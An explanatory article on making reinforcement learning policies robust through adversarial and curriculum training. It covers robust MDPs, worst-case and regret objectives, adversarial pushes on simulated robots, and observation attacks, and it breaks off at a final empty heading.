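# Curriculum and adversarial training for robust reinforcement learning policies

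## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning policy to be robust?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Such policies play video games, steer simulated cars and keep walking robots upright.

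A policy is robust if it keeps performing well when conditions differ from those in training. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in deployment despite slight changes of conditions or minor perturbations. To apply this definition, one must specify which changes count, how large they may be, and whether the policy should do well on average over all of them or in the worst of them. Different choices can lead to very different policies.

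Two families of training methods are meant to make policies robust. Adversarial training trains the policy against an opponent that chooses disturbances or situations to make it fail. Curriculum learning orders training by difficulty, so that the policy meets hard conditions once it can learn from them.

### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a probability distribution over starting states, and the transition probabilities P. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. For a walking robot, the state would be the positions and speeds of its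 joints, an action would be a set of motor torques, the reward might be the distance covered, and physics would determine P. Often the policy cannot access the full state and works from an observation of it, such as a camera image.

The return is the total reward that a policy collects in one episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Since chance plays a part, the quantity to maximize is the expected return of a policy π under transition probabilities P:

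R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the expected value, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

### Why a high average return is not enough

Training takes a very large number of episodes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) points out that running them on real machines is expensive, slow and dangerous, so researchers often train a policy in a simulator and then transfer it. The simulator's physics never quite match the world's, a mismatch known as the reality gap. The paper gives the example of a walker that learns on carpet and then has to cross ice. In the formula above, training maximized R(π, P) for one P, but the policy now faces another P that it was never rewarded for handling.

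Besides unfamiliar physics, robustness depends on which rule a policy has learned, because several quite different rules may earn the same return in training. In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier research found that trained agents steer by the opponent's paddle. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent do not reveal this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

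In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested how common such shortcuts are by making games easier. In their version of Pong, the opponent freezes whenever the ball travels towards the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a road, the cars stand still. More than 120 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and a variation. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. The best of the standard deep agents, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other deep agents fell further. IMPALA's average across a broader set of variations was still above the human reference score, so these agents had learned something, but a player that gets worse when the cars stop moving has not learned to cross a road in the sense its designers intended.

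Training on many different conditions helps only partly, because a policy can have a high average score and still fail badly in a rare condition. Suppose one road in a hundred is icy. A driving policy that scores 100 on every dry road and 0 on the icy one averages 99, which beats a policy that scores 98 everywhere.

### What can change, and who changes it

A threat model states what may differ from training, and by how much. The limit on the size of the change is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty test tasks, sort the possible changes by where they enter the loop between policy and environment. The main targets are these:

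- The dynamics, meaning the physics that turn an action into a next state. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, varies gravity and the friction between fingertip and key.
- The actions. A motor may execute something other than the command it received. In the tests of *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a random action replaces the policy's own with a fixed probability at each step.
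- The observations. A sensor adds noise, or an attacker feeds the policy a false state close to the true one.
- The layout of the environment. In one of Gu and colleagues' tasks a robot arm must open a door whose distance and handle height vary together.
- Other agents. The same collection contains a door task in which a second robot arm gets in the way of the first.

Rewards can also be corrupt, but that matters mainly while the policy is still learning from them.

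Observation attacks and changes in dynamics harm a policy in different ways. Schott and colleagues note that a false observation does not alter the true state of the environment, and affects future states only if it changes the policy's action. A change in dynamics alters the next state directly, even if the policy takes the same action. A policy that is unaffected by small sensor errors can therefore still fail when the dynamics change, such as when a walking robot steps onto ice.

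Robustness also depends on whether disturbances are random or chosen by an opponent. Gu and colleagues disturbed the observations of a simulated four-legged robot with uniform random noise and, within the same range, with noise chosen by a language model that was given the task, the current state and the reward. The chosen noise lowered the robot's return more, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. In a separate test on a running robot, the return under random noise fell fastest when the policy had been trained without noise.

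### The robust Markov decision process

The robust MDP turns the idea of a worst case into a formula. It replaces the single P with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition probabilities that might be the true ones. One way to build the set is to estimate P from data and then admit everything within ε of the estimate, with a smaller ε for transitions that occur often in the data. The aim is then to find the policy whose worst return over the whole set is highest:

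max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) )

Researchers commonly read this max-min objective as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, then picks the P under which that policy performs worst.

Grand-Clément gives a small example in which memory improves a policy's guaranteed return under uncertainty. From a starting state, an agent takes one of two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the start. Which action leads to the good state is fixed in advance, but the agent doesn't know which it is. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin at every visit, which earns half of the possible return. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, observe the result, and from then on take the action that leads to the good state. With γ = 0.9, this raises the guaranteed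 return from about 2.4 to about 4.3, out of a possible 4.7. Memory helps because the agent can learn about the transition probabilities P while it acts. It brings no such gain in an ordinary MDP, where the designer already knows P.

Worst cases are also hard to compute. For a general uncertainty set, even deciding whether one fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, so no known efficient method works on every instance. Researchers usually assume rectangularity, which means that the probabilities in each state, or for each state-action pair, can vary independently of all the others. Robust value iteration, an adapted form of dynamic programming, then finds the best policy efficiently, at least when the uncertainty set is convex. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, still makes this assumption to keep the problem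 tractable.

A rectangular adversary makes planning pessimistic. It can choose the most harmful wind at each spot, so a drone may face a headwind in one place and a tailwind a metre further on, although real wind does not behave like that. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) uses the drone example to argue more broadly that planning only for the worst weather may be too cautious, because the weather does not respond to the drone's policy.

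Abate and colleagues also show that the worst case can fail to distinguish a good policy from a poor one. In their example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another reaches it with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The second action is better for every ξ above zero. But the worst case is ξ = 0, where both actions earn nothing, so the max-min objective rates them equal. To break such ties, they propose choosing, from the policies with the best worst case, one for which no other policy does at least as well under all possible transition probabilities and better under some.

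### Three ways to train for changed conditions

Exact methods of this kind suit problems with a finite and fairly small set of states. For a neural network that takes camera images as input, researchers use approximations, mostly by changing the conditions the policy is trained under.

Domain randomization is the simplest approach. The designer fixes a range for each uncertain parameter, such as friction or mass, and the simulator draws new values at random for each episode. The policy learns to do well on average across the ranges. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) object in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that this guarantees nothing about a particular hard configuration. Blocks scattered at random over a grid almost never form a maze, so a policy trained on such grids gets very little practice with mazes.

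Curriculum learning selects or orders training conditions by difficulty or by the policy's progress. The term dates from 2009, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues compared the method with the way schools start from simple concepts. It is useful in reinforcement learning because an untrained policy that never reaches the exit of a hard maze never receives a reward to learn from. A curriculum can increase the size of the maze, the roughness of the ground or the strength of a disturbance. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* schedules the radius ε of the uncertainty set itself. What the policy becomes robust to depends on which conditions the designer includes, not on their order alone.

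Adversarial training tries to find the inner minimum of the max-min objective directly. An adversary searches for cases the policy handles badly, rather than leaving them to chance, and the policy trains on those cases. Pinto and colleagues, for instance, trained a second policy to push a simulated robot off balance while the first learned to stay on course. In other methods, the adversary computes false observations or generates whole environments.

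The adversary's strength has to be chosen carefully. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that disturbances add up over an episode, so an attack that is too aggressive makes the task unsolvable and removes the learning signal, while one that is too weak teaches little robustness. This is the main reason to combine adversarial training with a curriculum, which can start with a weak adversary and strengthen it as the policy improves.

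### Average, worst case, CVaR and regret

These methods do not all pursue the same goal, as a small example shows. The example has four equally likely environments, each a fully specified setting such as a single maze, and only three possible policies. The table gives the policies' returns.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
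| Policy B | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Policy C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best available | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

A has the highest average return, at (10 + 10 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 5.5, compared with (8 + 8 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 5.25 for B and 1 for C. Domain randomization trains a policy to maximize average return.

C ranks first by worst-case return, because its lowest return is 1 and the lowest return of both A and B is 0. Maximizing the worst-case return is called the max-min objective.

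Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the average and the worst case. It is the average result over a chosen fraction of cases, starting from the worst. With the fraction at one half, CVaR averages each policy's two lowest returns, which gives (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 for A, (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5 for B, and 1 for C, so B ranks first. At one quarter, only the single worst environment counts, and C is best again. When the fraction is one, CVaR is the plain average and A ranks first.

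According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), CVaR also equals the expected return after an adversary has shifted probability towards bad outcomes, where α is the chosen fraction and no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely. At α = ½, the adversary can raise an environment's probability from ¼ to ½, so it puts all the weight on the two worst environments, which gives the same numbers as before. The outcomes may be environments, as here, or single episodes within one environment. Pinto and colleagues aim to optimise CVaR over possible physics. In their method, the force available to the adversary plays the role of α, and more force means training on a worse tail.

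Regret is the best achievable return in an environment minus the return the policy gets there. The best available returns are 10, 10, 5 and 1, which gives:

- Policy A: 0, 0, 3 and 1, so its largest regret is 3.
- Policy B: 2, 2, 0 and 1, so its largest regret is 2.
- Policy C: 9, 9, 4 and 0, so its largest regret is 9.

The minimax regret criterion favours the policy whose largest regret is smallest, and that is B.

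Most of the disagreement comes from environment 4, where no policy scores more than 1. The worst-case choice depends entirely on this environment, so it loses 9 points in each of the first two environments to gain one point in the last. Regret gives little weight to an environment where no policy can do well. Dennis and colleagues found the same problem in training, where an adversary that simply minimizes the policy's return builds mazes with no path to the goal. Every policy fails in these mazes, so they teach nothing. Regret in such a maze is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by building it.

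They also proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that every return is clearly a success or a failure. The gap between the two classes must be wider than the spread within either. Maximising the worst-case return may not select such a policy. If one policy returns 0 in each of two environments and another returns 100 and −1, it selects the first. Maximising the average return may also fail to select such a policy. In another of their examples, it ranks policies that average 80 above one that averages 75 and never fails.

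A weakness of regret is that it depends on which policies are available. Adding a policy D with returns of 14, 0, 0 and 0 to the table raises the best available return in environment 1 to 14. The largest regret of A becomes 4 and that of B becomes 6, so the choice switches from B to A, even though D would not be chosen itself because its largest regret is 10. For a real task, the best achievable return is also unknown, so any training method based on regret has to estimate it.

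This example has exact returns and only four environments. For a real policy, engineers measure returns under the attacks and conditions they think to try, and good results in these tests are called empirical robustness. Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every case in a stated set, including those nobody tested.

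## How does training against physical disturbances work?

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains two neural networks in the same simulation. The policy has to walk, hop or balance, while an adversary receives the same state and pushes on the simulated body at every time step. The idea comes from H∞ control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance of limited size. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya applied it to reinforcement learning in 2005, and Pinto and colleagues extended it to deep neural networks in 2017.

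### The two-player game

The adversary's reward at each step is the negative of the policy's reward, so whatever one gains the other loses. Such a game is called zero-sum. If π is the policy and ν the adversary, training aims at

max over π of ( min over ν of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] )

where each reward now depends on the state and on both players' actions. This is the max-min objective of the robust MDP, except that the adversary chooses forces rather than transition probabilities. Solving the game exactly is too expensive for continuous movements, so Pinto and colleagues alternate between the players:

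1. Give both networks random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary, run episodes, and update the policy several times to raise its return.
3. Freeze the policy, run new episodes, and update the adversary several times to lower that return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few hundred rounds.

The argument for training a policy against pushes is that an error in the simulator's physics, such as a wrong mass or the wrong floor friction, has the same effect as an extra force. Suppose the simulator gives a body the mass m, but its true mass is m + Δm. The real body obeys (m + Δm)a = F, which rearranges to ma = F − Δm·a. The simulated body moves exactly like the heavier one if an extra force of −Δm·a acts on it. Higher friction likewise acts as an extra force at the points of contact, against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands every force up to some limit would then withstand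 every modelling error equivalent to such a force.

Training against physical disturbances works only if the adversary can push in the right places. The designer chooses those places, usually where the body is weakest. A push on a robot's foot cannot exactly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso, so researchers have to test whether a policy trained with such pushes can also handle the added weight.

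The game is also an approximate way to optimise CVaR. An earlier method, EPOpt, runs the policy under many randomly drawn masses and frictions and trains only on the episodes with the lowest returns, whereas a trained adversary produces bad episodes directly. The match is only approximate because no formula converts a limit on the adversary's force into the fraction of worst cases that CVaR averages over. An exact correspondence exists for exponential utility, a different risk measure that gives very bad returns exponentially more weight. According to *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL*, the equilibrium of a zero-sum game against a hypothetical adversary yields the optimal policy under that measure.

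### What the first experiments found

Pinto and colleagues used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. For each task, they trained 50 policies with an adversary and 50 without, using different random starting points. The table gives the return of the best policy of each kind when tested without disturbances.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Trained without adversary | Trained with adversary |
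|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three links in fluid) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

The best policies gained 7% and 8% on two tasks and lost about 1% on two others. The average over all 50 policies rose on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved. Much of the benefit therefore came from having fewer bad training runs.

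Adversarially trained policies held up better than ordinary ones when each finished policy was frozen and faced a new adversary trained against it, as expected after practice against similar opponents. The more informative tests applied no adversarial force and instead changed the mass of the torso or pole, the friction, or both, which the adversary never did in training. When friction differed from training, ordinary policies lost much of their return and adversarially trained policies lost less. The adversarially trained policies also did better for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The paper reports these gains only as graphs.

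The adversary's behaviour on Hopper suggests why the training carried over. While the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduced the friction under the foot and so imitated a slippery floor using only forces.

### When the adversary is too strong

Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and in the extreme make the task impossible.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found milder versions of this in a driving simulation. A car had to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road while an adversary altered its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. Under zero-sum rewards, the adversary's best choice was almost always the largest disturbance. Some policies became too cautious, while others failed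 so often early in training that they settled into poor driving and never recovered. Policies also overfitted to the constant maximum push because it was predictable.

Their remedy makes the adversary partly cooperative:

adversary's reward = −(policy's reward) + bonus

The adversary earns the bonus whenever its disturbance stays below the maximum. An untrained policy fails under almost any disturbance, so at first the adversary loses little by pushing gently and collects the bonus. As the policy improves, gentle pushes no longer make it fail, and the adversary gets more reward by pushing harder, even without the bonus.

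The bonus was not enough by itself. Ma and colleagues compared a policy from ordinary training with four adversarial policies, which combined either reward scheme with either alternating training or fictitious self-play. In fictitious self-play, each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour rather than against the latest version. Two tests changed the car itself, by limiting how fast the steering could turn or by varying the distance between the axles. In those tests, only fictitious self-play with the bonus made driving safer than ordinary training did, though it slightly reduced the reward. Most of the other adversarial policies drove less safely and earned less reward than the ordinary one.

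A fixed limit on the adversary's strength also forces a compromise between performance under the original physics and robustness to changes in it. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) measured this on MuJoCo tasks in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*. They blended the adversary's motor command into the policy's. When the adversary's share was 20%, returns under the original physics fell sharply on Hopper and HalfCheetah. At 1% they held steady, but in most tasks the 20% policies coped better with a changed mass. Liu and colleagues therefore adjust the share during training, based on how the distance between the two commands compares with a running average. The resulting policies did better than ordinary ones when the physics changed. Other methods strengthen the attack on a schedule, an approach best known from work on corrupted observations.

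*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a risk term from the adversary's reward. The term grows in risky states, such as when a walker's torso drops below a set height. The adversary therefore gains less by pushing a body that is already falling, when the policy has little left to learn. On a running task, weakening the attack in risky states gave higher returns than ignoring risk, while strengthening it there made training much less stable.

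Wu and colleagues' second change is to penalize disagreement between the two critics, the networks that estimate future return during training. The underlying algorithm uses the lower of the two estimates to avoid overestimating the return. Adversarial pushes make the critics disagree more, so the lower estimate becomes systematically too low.

They tested the combined method on four tasks with altered friction, mass and joint damping and no adversary present. It had the highest average on all four. It also did best among the adversarially trained methods when a new adversary attacked the frozen policies, scoring 300 on the running walker against 258 for Pinto's method. But each method had only five training runs, so some of the apparent gain may be noise. On the hopping task, the spread between runs (191) was as large as the average (190). The results for the critic penalty are also erratic: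 a weight of 0.0001 or 0.01 raised the average robustness score on every task, while 0.001 lowered it on every task.

### When the policy overfits to one adversary

A weaker adversary can still be too predictable. The difficulty is easiest to see when the adversary acts through the policy's own actions, a setting that Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, put into exact form. In their noisy version, the policy chooses action a, the adversary chooses ā, and the body executes

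(1 − α)a + αā

where α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength. Tessler and colleagues proved that the best policy in this game may have to be random.

A policy that randomizes its actions can be more robust to an adversary than one that doesn't. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, α is one half, so that the executed action is the average of the policy's action a and the adversary's action ā, and the reward is the square of the executed action. If the policy always plays the same a, the adversary can play −a and reduce the reward to 0. If the policy instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't cancel both, and the expected reward is (1 + ā²)/4, which is at least ¼ for any ā.

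The adversary may need to randomise for the same reason. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If a single adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there. Without the wind, or with wind from the south, leaning north may topple it. Adding random noise to each gust does not solve this, because the gusts cancel out over time. The robot needs to practise in strong, sustained wind that could come from either side.

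One method trains several adversaries at once, each from a different random initialization, and draws one at random for each episode. If the policy learns to compensate for one adversary's push, another can exploit this by pushing the opposite way. The chosen adversary adds its own commands, which are limited to a quarter of the policy's range, to the policy's commands.

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues tested policies against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against it but very poorly against those from other runs, while policies trained against three did well against all of them.

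They also tested the policies on eight conditions per task in which friction was high on some parts of the body and low on others. An adversary that only alters motor commands probably cannot reproduce these conditions. The table gives average returns over ten training runs. Domain randomization here means training with overall mass and friction drawn at random from ranges that include the tested extremes.

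| Task | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Extra adversaries helped a great deal on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. A single adversary was generally better than none in these tests, but when mass and friction changed across the whole Hopper, policies trained with one adversary averaged 1094, against 1182 for ordinary training. That conflicts with Pinto's results. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the results differ because Pinto hand-picked the points of attack, which may have given the adversary more useful forces.

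Domain randomization was the most robust method on two tasks and the least robust on HalfCheetah, where the policy had concentrated on low friction and neglected the rest of the friction range. When the researchers moved that range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method there too. Populations of adversaries did not need this tuning, which is a stronger reason to use them than their scores.

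On Hopper, robustness increased with the number of adversaries up to three, then tended to decline. The total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary got less as more were added, and the researchers suspect that the policy learned to exploit poorly trained opponents. They had no theory of why using several adversaries helps, and asked whether a single adversary with its own source of randomness would work as well.

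### Why alternating training may not converge

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether alternating updates reach the equilibrium of the game at all. They studied linear-quadratic control, one of the simplest standard models in the field, where the next state is a linear function of the present one:

x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw

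Here x is the state, u the policy's action and w the disturbance. The cost at each step is Qx² + Rᵤu² − R_w w². The policy tries to keep this cost low, and the adversary tries to raise it. The last term penalizes the adversary for using force. Both players can respond in proportion to the state, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so in one dimension training only needs to find two numbers, K and L.

Their example has A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = Rᵤ = 1 and R_w ≈ 2.07. Substituting these gives:

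- next state: x′ = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)x
- cost of the step: (1 + K² − 2.07L²)x²

The system is stable when the factor in the first line lies between −1 and 1, because the state then shrinks towards zero. At the equilibrium, K is about −5.50, L is about 0.88, and the factor is 0.36.

Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 with no disturbance. The factor is 0.63, so the system is initially stable. When the adversary's training raises L to about 2.5, the factor reaches 1 and the state stops shrinking. Each step still adds about 9.5x² to the policy's cost, so the total cost is infinite. The adversary's problem has no finite solution, and its training pushes L into the unstable region.

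A start at K = −6.6 avoids this, and the adversary settles at L ≈ −2.56. The policy then trains against that fixed adversary. The cost formula credits the policy for the force the adversary uses, so each step now costs (K² − 12.6)x², which is negative once K is above about −3.5. The factor is 2.32 + 0.45K, which reaches 1 at K ≈ −2.9. Above that value, the policy's total cost falls without limit as the state grows. Given enough updates, however small, the policy learns to destabilise the system it should control.

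Zhang and colleagues proved that two precautions together prevent this. First, the starting policy must already keep the system stable against the worst adversary, which K = −6.6 does but K = −4.6 does not. Second, the policy must change in small steps, with the adversary trained to convergence after each one. Every intermediate policy then stays stable against its worst adversary, and the policy approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/N after N steps. If the starting policy fails the first condition, they adjust K until the H∞ norm, which measures how strongly the system amplifies disturbances, falls below 1. After this adjustment, training from K = −4.6 also converged, even when the policy and adversary alternated single updates.

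The proof covers only linear systems. Neural-network policies for walking robots are not linear, and simulated episodes end before a cost can become infinite, so the example does not imply that training will fail in MuJoCo. It does show that alternating updates are not guaranteed to work in general, and that the result can depend on the starting policy and on how long each player trains before the other's turn.

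Convergence is easier to prove when the adversary sometimes replaces the policy's action than when it blends its own action with the policy's. In the probabilistic version by Tessler and colleagues, the body executes the adversary's action with probability α and the policy's action otherwise. They liken this to a sudden shove, and the noisy version, which blends the actions, to a constant force. With replacement, the expected result of a step is (1 − α) times the result of the policy's action plus α times the result of the adversary's. Since the two choices do not interact within a step, neither player needs to randomise, and the game is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set.

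Tessler and colleagues' algorithm finds the best policy for the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards the most harmful actions. Each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium value by at most 1 − η + γη. For a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that is 0.9 with full steps (η = 1) and 0.95 with half steps (η = 0.5). The theorem assumes finitely many states and exact calculation, which neural networks only approximate. In MuJoCo, they found that both versions produced policies that coped with changed masses, and returns improved even without disturbances.

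### Training without a separate adversary

The method by Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, has no second network to train. It puts the adversary inside the critic. An ordinary critic estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action. The modified critic assumes that the worst small change δ will hit that next action:

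Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ]

With exact calculation, repeated updates make this estimate converge to the policy's return against its strongest possible adversary. In practice, a few steps of gradient descent find an approximate δ. The policy then trains on a weighted mix of the modified critic and an ordinary one, to avoid losing too much performance when there are no disturbances.

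Nie and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with Tessler's method. On HalfCheetah without disturbances, their policy scored 12,088, the ordinary one 9,745 and the better of Tessler's two versions only 1,461. This contradicts Tessler's finding that action-robust training improves undisturbed returns, and suggests that results for two-player training depend heavily on the implementation. Under the strongest attack, the three scored 3,228, 2,941 and 676, so even the new method lost almost three quarters of its undisturbed return. All the attacks changed actions, the same kind of disturbance as in training, so the comparison did not test how the policies would perform with a different mass or floor.

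### Robust reward is not the same as safety

In all these methods, the adversary tries to lower the return. A policy can keep its return high under attack and still break a safety limit if doing so reduces the reward only slightly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains two adversaries, one that lowers the return and one that drives the system towards a safety violation.

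Safety under disturbances also depends on the system's current state. If a car is heading for a wall too fast to stop in time, no policy can prevent the crash. Li and colleagues define the robust invariant set as the states from which some policy can stay within the safety limits forever, whatever the adversary does. Their method learns one policy for safety, which estimates this set, and another for the task. Inside the set, the task policy maximizes reward using only actions that keep the system there. Outside the set, it copies the safety policy to keep violations of the limits small.

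This procedure provably converges when states and actions are finite. The practical version uses neural networks to estimate the boundary of the set. It stayed safe in the paper's benchmarks under both kinds of attack, but an error in the estimated boundary could let the policy enter a state from which a violation is unavoidable.

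## How are policies trained to withstand corrupted observations, and why strengthen the attack gradually?

A policy that withstands pushes can still fail when its sensor readings are wrong. Glare can blind a camera, a position estimate can drift, and an attacker can broadcast false satellite signals to a drone. Researchers prepare policies for these errors by training them against an adversary that alters their observations.

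### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues gave the problem its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds an adversary ν to an ordinary MDP. Each step goes as follows:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a false state s̃ = ν(s) within distance ε of s.
3. The policy sees only s̃ and chooses an action a.
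4. The reward and the next state depend on a and on the true state s.

Most researchers measure the distance by the largest change to any single number in the observation. In a game image whose pixels have brightness levels from 0 to 255, a budget of ε = 5/255 lets the adversary shift every pixel by up to five levels, about 2% of the range.

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state, but Zhang's group showed that an SA-MDP may not. Suppose there are two states, L and R. Going left earns 1 in L and 0 in R, going right does the reverse, and the episode ends after one action. If ε is large enough, the adversary can make either state look like the other. Always going left guarantees 1 in L and always going right guarantees 1 in R, but no policy can guarantee both. Tossing a coin guarantees an expected reward of ½ in each state, but it still earns only ½ on average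 when there is no attack, while the optimal policy for the ordinary MDP would earn 1.

Robustness reduces normal performance in this example because the adversary can make one state look like another that needs a different action. With a smaller ε, the policy could go left for every reading near L and right for every reading near R, and would earn 1 with or without an attack. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies this more favourable case, allowing only false states that leave the best action unchanged. Earlier work had proved that, under this restriction, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, so in principle a policy can withstand small observation errors without losing any normal performance.

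### How an attacker finds a harmful observation

The simplest attacks use the policy network's own gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether to raise or lower each number in the observation to make the policy's preferred action less likely, then changes them all in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within ε of the original observation whenever a step goes too far. Both attacks require access to the network and target one decision at a time.

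An attack that only prevents the policy's preferred action may do little harm, because the next-best action may be almost as good. To generate attacks for training, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, therefore look for the false observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state. One network determines which action the policy takes, and a separate copy estimates that action's value.

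### Penalizing different actions at nearby observations

Zhang's group's 2020 defence adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + κ · max over s̃ within ε of s of D( π(·|s), π(·|s̃) )

Here π(·|s) is the policy's probability distribution over actions in state s, D measures how much two distributions differ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. D is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Many robot policies draw each motor command from a bell curve. If its width σ is fixed, the KL divergence for one motor is the squared difference between the two average commands, divided by 2σ². The penalty therefore pushes the policy to give nearly the same command for every reading within ε of the true one.

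Finding the exact maximum for a deep network takes too much computation. Implementations either search for a bad s̃ with gradient steps, which may miss the worst one, or calculate an upper bound on how much the network's output can change. RADIAL, a 2021 method, combines the ordinary loss with one calculated from such bounds.

Li and colleagues retested the penalty in 2025 on walking robots in the MuJoCo simulator. They trained 17 policies per method, reported the median one, and attacked it in six ways. The ordinary policy for Ant had an average return of 5,381 without an attack and −3,107 under the worst attack. With the penalty, the policy averaged 5,367 and 2,355. The penalty barely reduced the return in normal conditions, but the worst attack still cut it by more than half.

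The penalty is weak partly because it is calculated for each state separately. It penalizes a changed command in mid-stride as much as the same change on the verge of a fall, and it doesn't account for how small errors add up over many steps. WocaR-RL, a method from 2022, gives the penalty more weight in states where a bad action could do more harm, measured as the value of the state minus the estimated value of the worst action there.

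### Learning the strongest adversary

In 2021, Zhang's group searched for a strategy of attack instead of a single bad observation. They noted that if the policy is fixed, finding its strongest adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary receives the true state, its action is the false state it shows to the policy, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Such an adversary can do less harm now to do more later, for instance by steering a walker into a posture from which the next error topples it. Training then alternates between the policy and the adversary, as in Pinto and colleagues' game with physical pushes.

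Learned attacks can be far stronger than random noise of the same size. In Li and colleagues' tests on Hopper, random noise reduced the ordinary policy's average return from 3,081 to 2,923, while a learned attack of the same size reduced it to 79.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, point out two drawbacks of using a learned adversary. The adversary must choose a value for every number in the observation, so it learns slowly when observations are large, and training a second agent roughly doubles the computation. A 2022 version reduces the first problem. Its adversary chooses only a target action for the policy, and a gradient step then finds an observation that pushes the policy towards that action.

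### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

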